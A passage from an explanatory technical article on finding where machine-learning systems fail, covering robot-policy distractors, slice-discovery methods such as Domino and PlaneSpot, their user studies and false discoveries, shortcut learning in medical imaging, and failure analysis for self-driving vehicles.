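5. Remove the demonstrations with the lowest totals and train the policy again.

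In the third step, $\pi_\theta(a'\mid s')$ is the probability that a policy with weights $\theta$ chooses the action, and $\ell(s,a)$ is its error in copying the demonstration at that moment. The matrix $H$ contains the second derivatives of the training error and accounts for how easily each combination of weights can change. The result is positive if learning from the demonstration makes the robot's action more likely. The fourth step counts this in the demonstration's favour if the robot succeeded and against it if the robot failed. An exact calculation would be impractical for a large network, so Agia and colleagues use approximations.

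In the bookshelf runs, the actions that led to failure were horizontal pulls against a white background. Other horizontal pulls against white in the demonstrations had made those actions more likely, so these demonstrations received low totals. After the researchers removed half of the demonstrations on this basis, the two movements were more evenly represented against white. The retrained policy succeeded in 21 of 25 runs (84%). If retraining had made no difference, a gap this large would occur less than 1% of the time.

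This is good evidence that the background was the cause, but the published tests used only a white background. Running the original policy against the dark background would have been the direct test. CUPID also ranks demonstrations, not features, so someone still has to look at the low-ranked ones and notice what they have in common. The comparison with Demo-SCORE may be slightly unfair, because Agia and colleagues used their own version of it, with runs from a single stage of training, whereas the original uses runs from several stages.

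The influence calculation also works when every run fails. In a second experiment, the robot had to put a box under a shelf. Eighty demonstrations showed it sliding the box, and 40 showed it lifting the box into position first. The researchers then changed how the weight was distributed inside the box, which made sliding unreliable. The policy always slid the box and failed every time, so Demo-SCORE had no successes to compare with the failures. CUPID raised the success rate to between 84% and 88%. The robot's camera could not have detected the change in weight distribution, so a method that compares images of failures and successes would have missed this cause even if some runs had succeeded.

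### Changing one property at a time

In the bookshelf experiment, the researchers knew about the distractor because they had planted it. An engineer with a finished robot can instead change one property of the scene at a time and see which changes cause failures. Yang, Dagli and colleagues (2026) did this in simulation in *RoboLab*, using policies that learned from recordings of real robots and follow written instructions. They report that ten backgrounds and four table textures lowered success by less than 5%. The next table shows success rates for three models from the company Physical Intelligence on two simple tasks, putting a banana, or a banana and a cube, into a bowl.

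| Change to the scene | $\pi_{0.5}$ | $\pi_0$-FAST | $\pi_0$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 85.0% | 70.0% | 25.0% |
| Table texture | 87.5% | 60.0% | 22.5% |
| Dim light | 90.0% | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| Overexposed light | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| External camera moved | 85.0% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Wrist camera moved | 60.0% | 25.0% | 10.0% |

Yang and colleagues don't list success rates for the unaltered scenes, so readers can't check the 5% figure. The models can still be compared. Too much light did no visible harm to the first two, but $\pi_0$ failed every run in it, despite succeeding in 70% of runs in dim light. Even with ten runs per condition, chance would rarely produce that contrast. Moving the wrist camera gave the lowest success rate in the table for two of the three models and the second lowest for $\pi_0$.

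Adding objects does more harm than changing textures. Yang and colleagues found that success fell for most policies as the number of objects on the table rose. Rasouli, Alban and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Distracted Robot*, using 6,000 simulated scenes with up to 12 extra objects. They left out objects that would make the instruction ambiguous, and limited how much of the target the extra objects could hide. From the original scenes to the cluttered ones, the success rate fell from 74.3% to 48.0% for the model CogACT, from 71.1% to 47.0% for $\pi_0$, and from 58.7% to 24.0% for SpatialVLA.

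*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) reports similar losses in newer models. With five or more other objects close to the target, every policy succeeded less than half as often as with none. The researchers kept only scenes that a planning program with full knowledge of the scene could solve, so the clutter had not made the task impossible. In a sample of 200 scenes, nearly all of the decline came from robots approaching or grasping the wrong object.

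Robotics papers call these extra objects "distractors", but some of them are relevant to the task. A can that blocks the arm's path changes the right movement, and a robot that treats the can as irrelevant will hit it. In the study by Rasouli and colleagues, $\pi_0$ and CogACT touched other objects in more than 80% of the cluttered scenes. A screwdriver next to a spoon doesn't affect which object is the spoon, yet some robots picked up the screwdriver. The large performance losses from clutter therefore come from both real obstacles and confusion over irrelevant objects. Guru and colleagues' sample suggests that confusion causes more of the loss, at least for picking up partly hidden objects.

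Training in cluttered scenes helps to some extent. On a real robot, Rasouli and colleagues trained $\pi_0$ on 42 examples of each skill without any extra objects, and it succeeded in 47% of the test scenes. After they added 45 examples per skill with extra objects, success rose to 65%. This more than doubled the number of examples, so part of the gain may have come from simply having more data.

The background barely mattered in RoboLab but misled the robot at the bookshelf, probably because of differences in training data. The RoboLab policies had learned from a large collection of recordings from many places, whereas the bookshelf policy had seen only two backgrounds, each linked to a particular movement. Training data don't explain every difference, though. For their simulated tests, Rasouli and colleagues used existing models, including $\pi_0$ and CogACT, which had both learned from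 the same two public collections. These two models had almost equal average success in clutter but shared only about 45% of their successes. A list of failure regions for one would be wrong for the other in many scenes, so engineers have to measure which features matter to failure for each system separately.

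## Methods that search for failure regions, and the people who read them

Before researchers can change one property of a robot's surroundings at a time, someone has to choose the properties. A folder of photographs has no list of columns to choose from, as a warehouse log does. *Failure-region search*, which papers call slice discovery or blindspot discovery, starts from the errors instead. A program groups similar-looking pictures that a classifier often gets wrong, and a person then describes what the pictures in each group have in common, as with CUPID's low-ranked demonstrations.

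Either step can produce a false failure region. The program may group pictures that failed for unrelated reasons, or the person may choose a description that also fits many pictures the classifier gets right.

### How the search works

Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, divide these methods into three steps.

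1. Represent each picture as a list of numbers, taken from inside a neural network, so that similar pictures have similar lists.
2. Shorten the lists, because grouping is usually easier with fewer numbers. Some methods skip this step.
3. Find groups of pictures that have similar lists and many errors.

| Method | Source of the numbers | Numbers kept | Way of grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | CLIP, a separate network trained on pictures and captions | 128 | Bell-shaped clusters |
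| PlaneSpot | The classifier under test | 2 | Bell-shaped clusters |
| Spotlight | The classifier under test | All | Bell-shaped clusters |
| Barlow | A separate network trained to resist small changes to its input | 20 | Decision tree |

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *DOMINO*, assume that every picture belongs to one of several hidden groups. Each group $S_j$ has a typical position among the CLIP numbers, a typical mix of true labels and a typical mix of predictions. Domino adjusts the groups to make this sum as large as possible:

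$$\sum_i \log \sum_j P(S_j)\,P(z_i\mid S_j)\,\big[P(y_i\mid S_j)\,P(\hat y_i\mid S_j)\big]^{\gamma}$$

Here $z_i$ is the list of numbers representing picture $i$, $y_i$ its true label and $\hat y_i$ the classifier's prediction. If $\gamma$ is zero, Domino groups pictures by appearance alone. If $\gamma$ is large, Domino favours groups that contain a single kind of error, even if the pictures look less alike.

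Domino also names each group. CLIP turns both phrases and pictures into lists of numbers that can be compared. Domino averages the lists for the pictures in a group, subtracts the average for the most common class in it, and picks the phrase that best matches the difference. If a classifier has learned to associate birds with the sky and reports birds in empty skies, the phrase should be something like "sky".

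PlaneSpot examines one class at a time. It reduces the classifier's internal representation of each input to two dimensions and adds a third, the classifier's confidence in the correct class multiplied by a weight $w$. It then clusters the resulting points and ranks the clusters by error rate times number of errors.

Barlow, the method of Singla and colleagues, keeps the 20 features that carry the most information about whether the classifier fails, and fits a decision tree with at most three levels. In one example, a classifier got 31% of purses wrong. When a feature that responds to buckles was weak, the error rate was 42%, and these pictures contained 64% of the errors, so the error rate for the remaining purses must have been about 21%. Singla and colleagues call this feature overemphasised rather than spurious, because a buckle is part of a purse. The tree looks the same whether a feature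 is overemphasised or spurious, so an engineer has to decide which it is.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino on 1,235 tasks with known failure regions, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. Domino identified 36% of the regions, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. For photographs, the phrase Domino ranked first was the region's name or a synonym in 35% to 41% of cases, depending on the type of region.

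When the failure region came from a correlation planted in the training data, a much simpler method outperformed Domino's way of grouping photographs. It sorts pictures by true and predicted label, so all false alarms form one group and all misses another. This probably works because a classifier that relies on the sky makes most of its false alarms on empty skies, so the group of false alarms nearly matches the region. Eyuboglu and colleagues warn that tools like Domino could give engineers a false sense of security, since a classifier may also fail in regions the search misses.

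### Planting every region

Researchers can count false discoveries only if they know all of a classifier's failure regions. Plumb and colleagues therefore used SpotCheck, a program that draws simple pictures of squares, circles, rectangles and text. The classifier predicts whether a picture contains a square. SpotCheck creates a failure region, such as "pictures with a square and a circle", by mislabeling every training picture in it.

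They made 100 set-ups, each with one to three planted regions. The pictures in each set-up varied in six to eight properties, and five to seven of those properties defined each region. Judged by the correct labels, the trained classifiers were right on about 99% of validation pictures outside the planted regions and almost none inside them. Each search method could return up to ten groups.

A returned group $H$ belongs to a planted region $B$ if at least 80% of its pictures lie in that region:

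$$\frac{|H\cap B|}{|H|}\ge 0.8$$

The search counts as finding a planted region if the returned groups that belong to it together contain at least 80% of its pictures. Several groups can count together because a person who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can combine them into "zebras". The *discovery rate* is the share of planted regions that the search finds. The *false discovery rate* here means the share of returned groups that belong to no planted region.

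| Method | Discovery rate, drawn pictures | False discovery rate, drawn pictures | Discovery rate, photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.48 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.09 | 0.14 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.07 | 0.38 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.03 | 0.09 |

Low false discovery rates are easier to achieve here than in practice. The model fails on almost every picture in a planted region and makes hardly any errors elsewhere. But in the warehouse, the robot carries 70% of its boxes safely over wet floors and drops a few on dry ones. Plumb and colleagues also left out set-ups in which a method found no region, so the rates don't cover a method's worst results.

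Many of the methods' errors came from merging planted regions into one group. If half of a group's pictures come from one region and half from another, the group matches neither and counts as a false discovery, even though every picture in it is a real failure. The search may also miss both regions. All four methods found a smaller share of the regions when there were more of them, which matters because earlier evaluations had mostly planted a single region. All except Spotlight also did worse on regions defined by more properties.

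Choosing a method's settings is also difficult. Plumb and colleagues tuned each method on 20 extra set-ups where they already knew the failure regions, which an engineer with a real classifier can't do. Two settings of Spotlight did almost equally well on average but performed very differently on regions defined by five, six or seven properties. There may therefore be no single setting that can find all the failure regions in one classifier.

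### Why nobody can count false discoveries in real photographs

Plumb and colleagues repeated the test with photographs from COCO, a public collection with labelled objects. In one set-up, the classifier had to detect animals, and the planted regions were "zebras" and "elephants with people". In 25 of 90 set-ups, the classifier did not learn every planted region from the mislabelled training pictures, so the researchers excluded those set-ups. They also lowered both 80% thresholds to 50%, because the task is harder with photographs. Even so, the best method, PlaneSpot, found only 48% of the planted regions.

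The researchers could not calculate a false discovery rate for photographs because they would have to know every failure region of the classifier. Finding them all would mean checking every describable set of photographs. If a search returns a group of giraffes behind fences, for example, the classifier may have learned to fail there even though nobody planted that region. The researchers can check this group by collecting more pictures of giraffes behind fences, but that shows only whether the classifier fails on that group.

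The ranking of methods also changes between benchmarks. Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, used a benchmark based on the one built for Domino. They measured the share of each method's ten top-ranked pictures in a group that lay in the planted region. For regions that were rare in training, the average was 52.5% for Domino, 28.7% for Spotlight and 18.1% for PlaneSpot, which had come first in both of Plumb and colleagues' tests. Their own method, MCSD, reached 61.1%. It links each picture to its nearest neighbours and selects a set with high error and many internal links. MCSD also came first for planted correlations, but with only 47.4%. Developers tend to report benchmarks on which their own method wins, so an engineer can't assume that the same method will be best for a new classifier.

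### A group that contains only errors

Plumb and colleagues describe how a search can create a false failure region even when the pictures in a group really do look alike. Suppose a test set contains 200 photographs of zebras with people, and the classifier is right on 90% of them. A search for errors may return just the 20 that the classifier got wrong. An engineer who sees only these pictures concludes that the classifier can't recognise zebras when people are present.

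The engineer has seen how common the description is among errors but needs to know how common errors are among pictures that fit the description. Bayes' rule connects the two:

$$P(\text{error}\mid\text{zebra with people})=\frac{P(\text{zebra with people}\mid\text{error})\;P(\text{error})}{P(\text{zebra with people})}$$

Suppose the test set has 1,000 pictures, of which the classifier gets 100 wrong. Zebras with people make up 20% of the errors (20 pictures) and 20% of the test set (200 pictures). Their error rate is therefore 10%, the same as the overall rate, so "zebras with people" is a false failure region. If the test set had contained only 40 such pictures, the same 20 errors would have meant an error rate of 50% and a real failure region. Because the errors are the same in both cases, the engineer can tell the cases apart only by also looking at the pictures that the classifier got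 right.

The warehouse operators would make the same mistake if they looked only at dropped boxes, found that most were brown, and forgot that most of the boxes they ship are brown. This false region can appear without a confounder, even with unlimited data.

The search methods make the mistake more likely because they favour groups with high error rates. In PlaneSpot, a large weight $w$ on confidence puts the misclassified zebras and the correctly classified ones in different clusters. A large $\gamma$ in Domino has a similar effect. A small value keeps all the zebras together but makes it harder to find regions where the classifier really fails.

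Some newer methods discard the correctly classified pictures from the start. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) works with classifiers that first predict properties people can understand, such as "dark skin" or "asymmetry", and then choose a class from these predictions alone. It takes the misclassified pictures and finds the properties that, if altered, would most change the final prediction. It then groups pictures in which the classifier made the same mistakes about those properties. Every group has an error rate of 100%, so the groups alone don't show how often the classifier fails on similar pictures.

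CB-SLICE does improve the explanations. Konforti and colleagues object that methods like Domino describe groups with an outside language model, so the descriptions may be unrelated to how the classifier reached its answer. CB-SLICE changes the predicted properties inside the classifier, so its explanation refers to something the classifier uses. However, it works only on classifiers that predict such properties as an intermediate step.

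### How often people draw the right conclusion

Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested what people conclude from these groups. They trained a network to recognise objects in COCO photographs and planted no failures in it. For each of five objects (airplanes, trains, giraffes, skis and broccoli), they took four groups from Domino and four from PlaneSpot. For comparison, they made four groups of randomly chosen errors.

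The 15 participants were computer science students with some training in machine learning. Each saw 12 groups without knowing which method had produced them. For each group, they saw up to 20 pictures, with red borders around the network's errors, and wrote down where they thought the network performed badly. They also marked the pictures that fitted their description. Three people saw each group, and the participants wrote 180 hypotheses altogether.

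To check a hypothesis, the researchers used CLIP to search for pictures of the object that fitted the description, then confirmed the matches by eye. They counted the hypothesis as correct if the network's accuracy on these pictures was at least 20 percentage points lower than on a general sample of pictures of that object. They could not find 15 matching pictures for 44 of the hypotheses, which left 136 hypotheses.

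| Source of the group | Correct hypotheses | Average number of 20 pictures that fitted |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 |
| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 |
| All | 51% | – |

Both methods produced groups in which significantly more pictures fitted the description than among random errors. But only Domino led to a significantly higher share of correct hypotheses, and about a quarter of the hypotheses from its groups were still wrong. An engineer who collected new training pictures for every hypothesis in the study would have spent about half the effort on regions where the network did not perform 20 points worse. Some of the wrong hypotheses may still describe smaller weaknesses.

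PlaneSpot's 49% in the user study and its false discovery rate of 2% in SpotCheck measure different things. SpotCheck tests whether the pictures in a group come from a region where the classifier fails. The user study tests whether the classifier does badly on all the pictures that a person's description covers. A group of 20 misclassified zebras can lead to a false description even if the search grouped them perfectly by appearance.

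In this study, the number of pictures in a group that fitted the description did not predict whether the hypothesis was correct, though many people would trust a description more if it fitted nearly all of them. That number had a correlation of 0.08 with the size of the accuracy gap and 0.06 with correctness. When at least 15 of the 20 pictures fitted, 60% of the hypotheses for Domino and PlaneSpot groups were correct, compared with 61% of all hypotheses about those groups. We would expect this from the zebra example, because misclassified zebras with people all fit the description whether or not the classifier usually fails on zebras with people.

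People also disagreed about what they saw. For 75% of the groups from Domino and PlaneSpot, at least one of the three viewers wrote a hypothesis with a different meaning from the others, and for 30% all three hypotheses had different meanings. In one group where the viewers agreed, they all wrote some form of "broccoli on pizza".

A hypothesis that passes this check may still not identify the cause. If the network does badly on broccoli on pizza, the reason could be the pizza around the broccoli, the small size of the pieces, or the cheese that covers them. Researchers would have to change one of these at a time to find out. The study used only 15 students and one network, so it also can't give a precise success rate for professional engineers. Several participants said they wanted more than the 20 pictures provided, and more pictures might have prevented some mistakes.

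Other user studies often measure whether people like a method. In *HiBug2* (2025), all four practitioners preferred a new search method to its predecessor on every criterion, including how useful its groups seemed for repairing the model. Johnson and colleagues' results give little reason to treat such preferences as evidence that the groups are real failure regions.

Letting people adjust the groups can introduce another kind of selection. *VISLIX* (2025) presents a tool in which experts type a description and move a slider to set how closely pictures must match it. One expert searched for cars in snow and set the slider so that the group included 5 false alarms and 8 missed cars. The tool reported that 38% of the detections were correct and that the model had found 27% of the cars, which implies only three correct detections. Snow may well hide cars, but a person who can see the errors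 while setting the slider can make almost any description look like a failure region. A fair test would fix the slider first and then count errors in new pictures.

### Whether people mind an irrelevant background

People who inspect a model also have to recognise when it relies on a feature it should not. Müller and Klausing (2026), in *When more precision is worse*, tested this with photographs of people near railway tracks. A simulated AI labelled each scene as dangerous or not. To explain the decision, the screen showed five other pictures that supposedly activated the AI in a similar way. If all five share a property with the original scene, this suggests the AI uses that property.

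The researchers varied four properties independently. Three were relevant to danger: how far the person was from the tracks, which way they faced and what they were doing. The fourth was the background, which differed only superficially because all the pictures came from one railway testing site. Each property either matched the original scene in all five pictures or differed from it in two or three. Each of the 59 participants completed 128 trials and rated how well the AI had done its job on a scale from 0 to 100.

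| Property | Average rating when it stayed the same | Average rating when it varied |
|---|---|---|
| Distance to the tracks | 60.1 | 48.5 |
| Direction the person faced | 58.4 | 50.2 |
| Action | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| Background | 55.0 | 53.6 |

An AI that judges danger well should keep the first three properties and ignore the background, so participants should have rated varied backgrounds higher. They instead rated them slightly lower, though the difference was not statistically significant. Forty participants rated both kinds of background within five points of each other, 14 preferred the same background, and only 5 preferred a varied one, so the average does not reflect a split between two strongly opposed groups.

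Participants even gave higher ratings to some combinations that pointed to a fault in the AI. When the distance to the tracks varied, which suggests that the AI ignored the most important property, they gave higher ratings if the background stayed the same. A model that had learned the background as a substitute for the real danger would show this pattern. An instruction video had warned participants that explanations could be too similar to the original picture and that such an AI might fail on other pictures.

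Müller and Klausing suggest that participants may have answered an easier question, which was whether each property matters for danger. The background doesn't, so they may have ignored it without considering what its repetition implied about the AI. The study did not ask directly whether the AI used the background, so some participants may have noticed the repetition without lowering their ratings. The participants were also novices, and engineers who look for spurious correlations every day might do better. Earlier studies found that explanations of this kind helped people detect a model's reliance on irrelevant features, but those features, such as watermarks, were usually easy to isolate. A background that repeats across whole scenes is probably harder to recognise as a problem.

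### Testing each hypothesis before reporting it

The simplest correction for the zebra problem is to find all the pictures that fit a description, including those the classifier got right. *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, a tool that does this for text. An engineer enters a description, and a language model checks every example in a dataset against it. The engineer can then compare the error rate for matching examples with the overall rate. Language models make this practical for descriptions that a keyword search can't capture, such as "related to a particular religion".

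Counting every match removes the distortion from looking only at errors, but a program that tries thousands of descriptions will still find some with high error rates by chance. Repantis and colleagues ran SliceLine, a search method for tables, on Claude Haiku 4.5's answers to the 115 LongBench questions, where the model's error rate was 51%. SliceLine found a group with a 93% error rate in which the document was relatively short, the question shared many words with it, and the text contained few names.

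A rough calculation shows how easily chance could produce such a group. Requiring three properties that each hold for half the questions leaves a group of about 14 questions. If errors were spread at random, the chance of at least 13 wrong answers in that group would be about 0.07%. But Repantis and colleagues tested 41 yes-or-no properties one at a time, and that many properties allow about 85,000 descriptions with three conditions, so dozens of groups would look this bad by chance.

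None of the 41 properties passed a test that uses shuffled properties and then a second set of questions. SliceLine's three-part description was not tested this way, so it could still be a real failure region.

They measured false reports by shuffling the model's errors among the questions, so that any pattern found was false, and repeating the audit 50,000 times. With the LongBench questions, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure selected at least one false pattern in 4.6% of these audits. Checking the selected patterns on separate questions reduced this to 1.4%. Their own procedure selected a false pattern in 23.0% of audits before the check and 8.5% after it. In a separate run with 1,000 shuffled properties instead of 100, the figure after the check was 3.7%. The check cut false reports by roughly two thirds with either procedure, and Benjamini–Hochberg produced fewer of them than the new procedure.

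If the auditor lists the groups in advance, a proof can replace simulation. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) tests whether a model performs differently for each listed subgroup of people and applies the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to the results. Under certain conditions, including that no subgroup is vanishingly rare, this limits the expected share of flagged subgroups that are flagged wrongly. The method doesn't help find subgroups missing from the list.

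*GH-ESD* automatically generates hypotheses about errors on photographs, then tests them. A language model proposes conditions that might cause errors, such as "bicycle partially occluded by a person", using general knowledge and descriptions of the pictures. A second model that can interpret images scores how well each object in the dataset fits each condition, from 0 to 1. The method keeps a condition only if errors become more frequent as the score rises. In one test, it kept "dumpsters that visually resemble trucks" but rejected "very distant cars", for which the error rate showed no consistent trend.

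The evaluation used failure regions that three computer vision researchers had defined from the errors of several object detectors. GH-ESD reported 102 conditions. Of these, 74% matched one of the regions, and together they covered 90% of the regions. HiBug2, which searches combinations of simple tags, reported 3,666 groups. Of these, 36% matched a region, and together they covered 71% of the regions. About 27 of GH-ESD's conditions and about 2,300 of HiBug2's groups therefore matched no region.

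Most of this improvement seems to come from better hypotheses. When the researchers replaced the trend test with a simple threshold on the error rate, a combined score for precision and coverage fell by only 3.7% on average. The trend test calculates the trend in many small sets of objects, which may contain as few as five, and keeps the steepest, so it can select a trend that arose by chance. A version that uses rank correlations and requires statistical significance scored about the same, and its results remained stable under the Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

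The benchmark also makes false discoveries less likely than they would be in practice. Its creators replaced every prediction outside the defined regions with the correct answer, so every remaining error belongs to a real region. An ordinary object detector also makes scattered errors, which a search can wrongly group into a region. The 74% therefore doesn't show how many false regions GH-ESD would report for a detector in use.

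A repair experiment provides more practical evidence. It started with a detector that scored 27.2 on a standard measure of accuracy for bicycles. Further training on all the available bicycle pictures raised the score to 28.6. Training that gave more weight to bicycles partly hidden by a person raised it to 33.6. This suggests that the region was worth finding, but the second retrained detector was also trained with a different method. Giving the same extra weight to a false region, or to randomly chosen bicycle pictures, would show how much of the gain came from having the right description.

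## Audits of medical and driving systems

When a hospital or carmaker deploys a system, nobody has a list of the distractors it might rely on. An auditor has to suspect a particular feature and then find a way to test it. In medicine, several of these suspicions have proved correct.

### Chest drains, hospitals and ink

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air and is easy to see on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a network that detects collapsed lungs. The network was trained on ChestX-ray14, a public collection of about 112,000 X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). A radiologist noted which test X-rays of collapsed lungs showed a drain. The researchers measured performance by *AUC*,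 the probability that the network scores a random X-ray with the condition higher than a random one without it. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for patients without one.

A patient with a drain already has a diagnosis, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed it. The gap doesn't prove that the network used the drain, because patients with drains may also have had larger collapses or been X-rayed in bed. Erasing the drain from the X-rays would be a more direct test.

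*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three US institutions. About 34% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital showed pneumonia, compared with 1% of those from the NIH. A network trained on X-rays from both had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University. Ranking patients only by which of the two hospitals they came from gave an AUC of 0.861. Another network could identify the hospital from the X-ray more than 99.9% of the time, so the pneumonia detector could easily have learned to do the same.

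The researchers also varied the strength of the correlation by resampling the training images. When pneumonia was ten times as common at one hospital as at the other, performance improved on new images from those two hospitals but not on images from the third. This is stronger evidence than the drop at Indiana alone, because that drop could also have come from differences in patients or in how pneumonia was labelled.

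Early in the COVID-19 pandemic, developers often took X-rays of infected patients from one collection and X-rays of other patients from another, so any difference between the collections predicted the disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, trained networks on such data. The AUC was above 0.99 on new X-rays from the same collections and below 0.8 on X-rays from elsewhere. The researchers examined what the networks responded to, using heat maps and a second network that altered X-rays to look more or less like COVID-19 cases. These methods highlighted the lungs, but also the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray and the position of the patient's shoulders.

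Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019) tested a commercial melanoma classifier on 23 melanomas and 107 harmless moles, using pictures of each lesion with and without violet surgical ink. Surgeons often mark suspicious lesions with this ink, so it may have accompanied melanomas in the training data. The classifier wrongly flagged 17 of the moles when they were unmarked and 58 when they were marked. Cropping the ink out of the pictures reduced the number to 3. The classifier detected 22 of the 23 melanomas without ink and all 23 with it.

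AUC fell only from 0.969 to 0.922, which would have hidden most of this problem. It compares the scores of marked moles with those of marked melanomas, so it hardly changes if ink raises every score. But a clinic uses one fixed threshold for all its patients, and at that threshold the ink more than tripled the false alarms.

This is the clearest evidence of the four that a particular distractor changed a system's answers, because each lesion served as its own comparison. Few audits are designed this way. Most compare groups of patients who also differ in other ways, so confounding can affect the audit as well as the system it examines.

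Newer models still pick up signals of this kind. Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024), in *The risk of shortcutting in deep learning algorithms for medical imaging research*, trained networks on more than 25,000 knee X-rays to predict whether a patient avoided beer or refried beans. The AUC was 0.73 for beer and 0.63 for beans. Knees don't reveal either habit, so the networks probably relied on traces of the patient's sex or the clinic that took the X-ray. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2025), a study from Microsoft Research, tested leading general-purpose models, including GPT-5, on medical questions with images. The models often answered correctly without the images. In some cases the patient's history in the question may have been enough for a sound diagnosis, but a high score on such a test does not show that a model can read an X-ray. Neither study audited a system in clinical use.

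Auditors can test only for shortcuts that someone suspects. Oakden-Rayner, a radiologist, knew that drains accompany collapsed lungs. Few people would think to check whether a knee X-ray predicts beer drinking, and a detector that relied on the same traces could pass every test for drains, ink and lettering. Automated searches for failure regions can suggest more candidates, but a person still has to interpret them.

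### From 61 scenario properties to ten

Engineers who test self-driving cars in simulators have a list of features because they have to specify every scenario. The list is usually too long to search completely. In *Identifying and Explaining Safety-critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles via Key Features*, Neelofar and Aleti (2022) shortened it with *instance space analysis*, which selects a few features and uses them to map the scenarios.

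They used 28,946 simulated scenarios in which Apollo, a self-driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, drove on four roads in San Francisco. In 12,930 of them, or 45%, the car hit something or came too close to it. Each scenario had 61 features, such as the car's initial speed, the number of pedestrians, the traffic light and the intensity of rain.

1. Rescale every feature to have mean zero and standard deviation one.
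2. Remove features that nearly duplicate another feature, and features that hardly correlate with the outcome.
3. Sort the remaining features into clusters. Two features count as close if their correlation $\rho$ is strong in either direction, so the distance between them is $1-|\rho|$.
4. Take one feature from each cluster. For every possible choice, train a model to predict which scenarios are unsafe, and keep the set of features with the lowest error.
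5. Place the scenarios on a flat map where each chosen feature, and the outcome, changes as steadily as possible from one side to the other.

The last step solves

$$\min\ \|F-BZ\|^2+\|Y-CZ\|^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad Z=AF$$

Here $F$ contains the selected features and $Y$ the outcomes. The matrix $A$ turns the features into two map coordinates, $Z$, while $B$ and $C$ estimate the features and outcomes from those coordinates. If the total error is small, the flat map has lost little information.

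Ten features remained. They describe the car's initial speed and braking, the traffic light, the numbers of other vehicles and obstacles, and whether there are pedestrians. They also give the distance, speed and size of the nearest obstacle and the distance of the fastest one. Unsafe scenarios were concentrated on one side of the map, where the car started slowly and braked hard, the nearest obstacle was close, and the traffic light was green or absent.

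The map also suggested how features combine. Hard braking was associated with collisions when the light was green or absent, but not when it was red. Neelofar and Aleti explain that without a red light, other vehicles travel at full speed and may hit the braking car from behind, whereas at a red light they have already slowed down or stopped.

Scenarios were usually safe when the nearest obstacle was moving very fast. Neelofar and Aleti suggest that these obstacles were large vehicles, which the sensors detect easily. That is plausible, but most of these scenarios also involved particular manoeuvres, such as changing lanes, which could explain the pattern instead. Engineers could test whether vehicle size matters by rerunning the scenarios with smaller vehicles.

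The selection can go wrong in two ways that a low prediction error would not reveal. The second step checks each feature's correlation with the outcome separately, so it can discard features that matter only in combination, like the causes in John and colleagues' yes-or-no example. The second and third steps also treat correlated features as substitutes. If wall colour and a wet floor nearly always occur together, the method keeps whichever predicts better in the available scenarios, which may be the wall colour.

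None of the four weather and light features made the final list. A simulator can reveal the effect of fog only if it reproduces what fog does to the car's sensors, so this result doesn't show that fog is harmless to self-driving cars, or even to Apollo on a real road.

Neelofar and Aleti tested the ten features by training five kinds of classifier on 80% of the scenarios and predicting the outcomes of the rest. They report high scores, but a distractor that predicts outcomes in one part of a test suite will usually predict them in the other part too. In a second study, on a lane-keeping system, they used a stricter check, training the classifiers on 1,294 roads from one road-generating program and testing them on 514 roads from another.

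The engineer can also use the map to measure how thoroughly a test suite covers the possible scenarios. The engineer combines the highest and lowest values of each feature, which gives $2^{10}=1{,}024$ extreme combinations for ten features, and uses them to draw the outer boundary of the map. Coverage is the share of the enclosed area that the tests fill. But before drawing the boundary, the engineer removes combinations that contradict strong correlations in the data, on the assumption that they are unlikely to occur. In the warehouse, this might remove "red box on a dry floor", the test that would show that colour doesn't matter. A suite could then have high coverage without separating a distractor from the real cause.

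### Grouping a truck's collisions

A commercial system may fail so rarely that engineers have no failures to analyse. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, studied the planner of a self-driving truck from Torc Robotics. In their scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck on a highway, and random errors distort the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position. A simple driving model from the research literature crashed in 40.1% of simulations. The commercial planner did not crash in any of 2,000 simulations, which suggests a failure rate below about 0.15% under these conditions.

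The researchers therefore used two methods to search for harmful errors. *Adaptive stress testing* uses reinforcement learning to train an agent that chooses the position errors. The reward is higher for errors that are likely under the noise model, and there is a penalty if the run ends without a collision. This method caused collisions in 94.6% of 300 runs. *Diffusion-based failure sampling* repeatedly generates sequences of errors, keeps the most dangerous 30% and learns to generate more like them. It caused only nine collisions in 300 runs, but the errors that caused them were much more likely.

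Warner and colleagues then grouped 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing.

1. They wrote each collision as a list of the position errors at every moment, lengthwise and sideways.
2. They used principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation between such lists.
3. They sorted these patterns into clusters and found three.
4. They converted each cluster back into a typical sequence of errors, which they call an "eigenfailure".
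5. They replayed these sequences in the original scenario and similar ones.

The replayed sequences caused collisions in every scenario tested. Most failure-region searches end with a group of failures and a description of it. Here the researchers also produced new cases that fitted the description and observed what happened.

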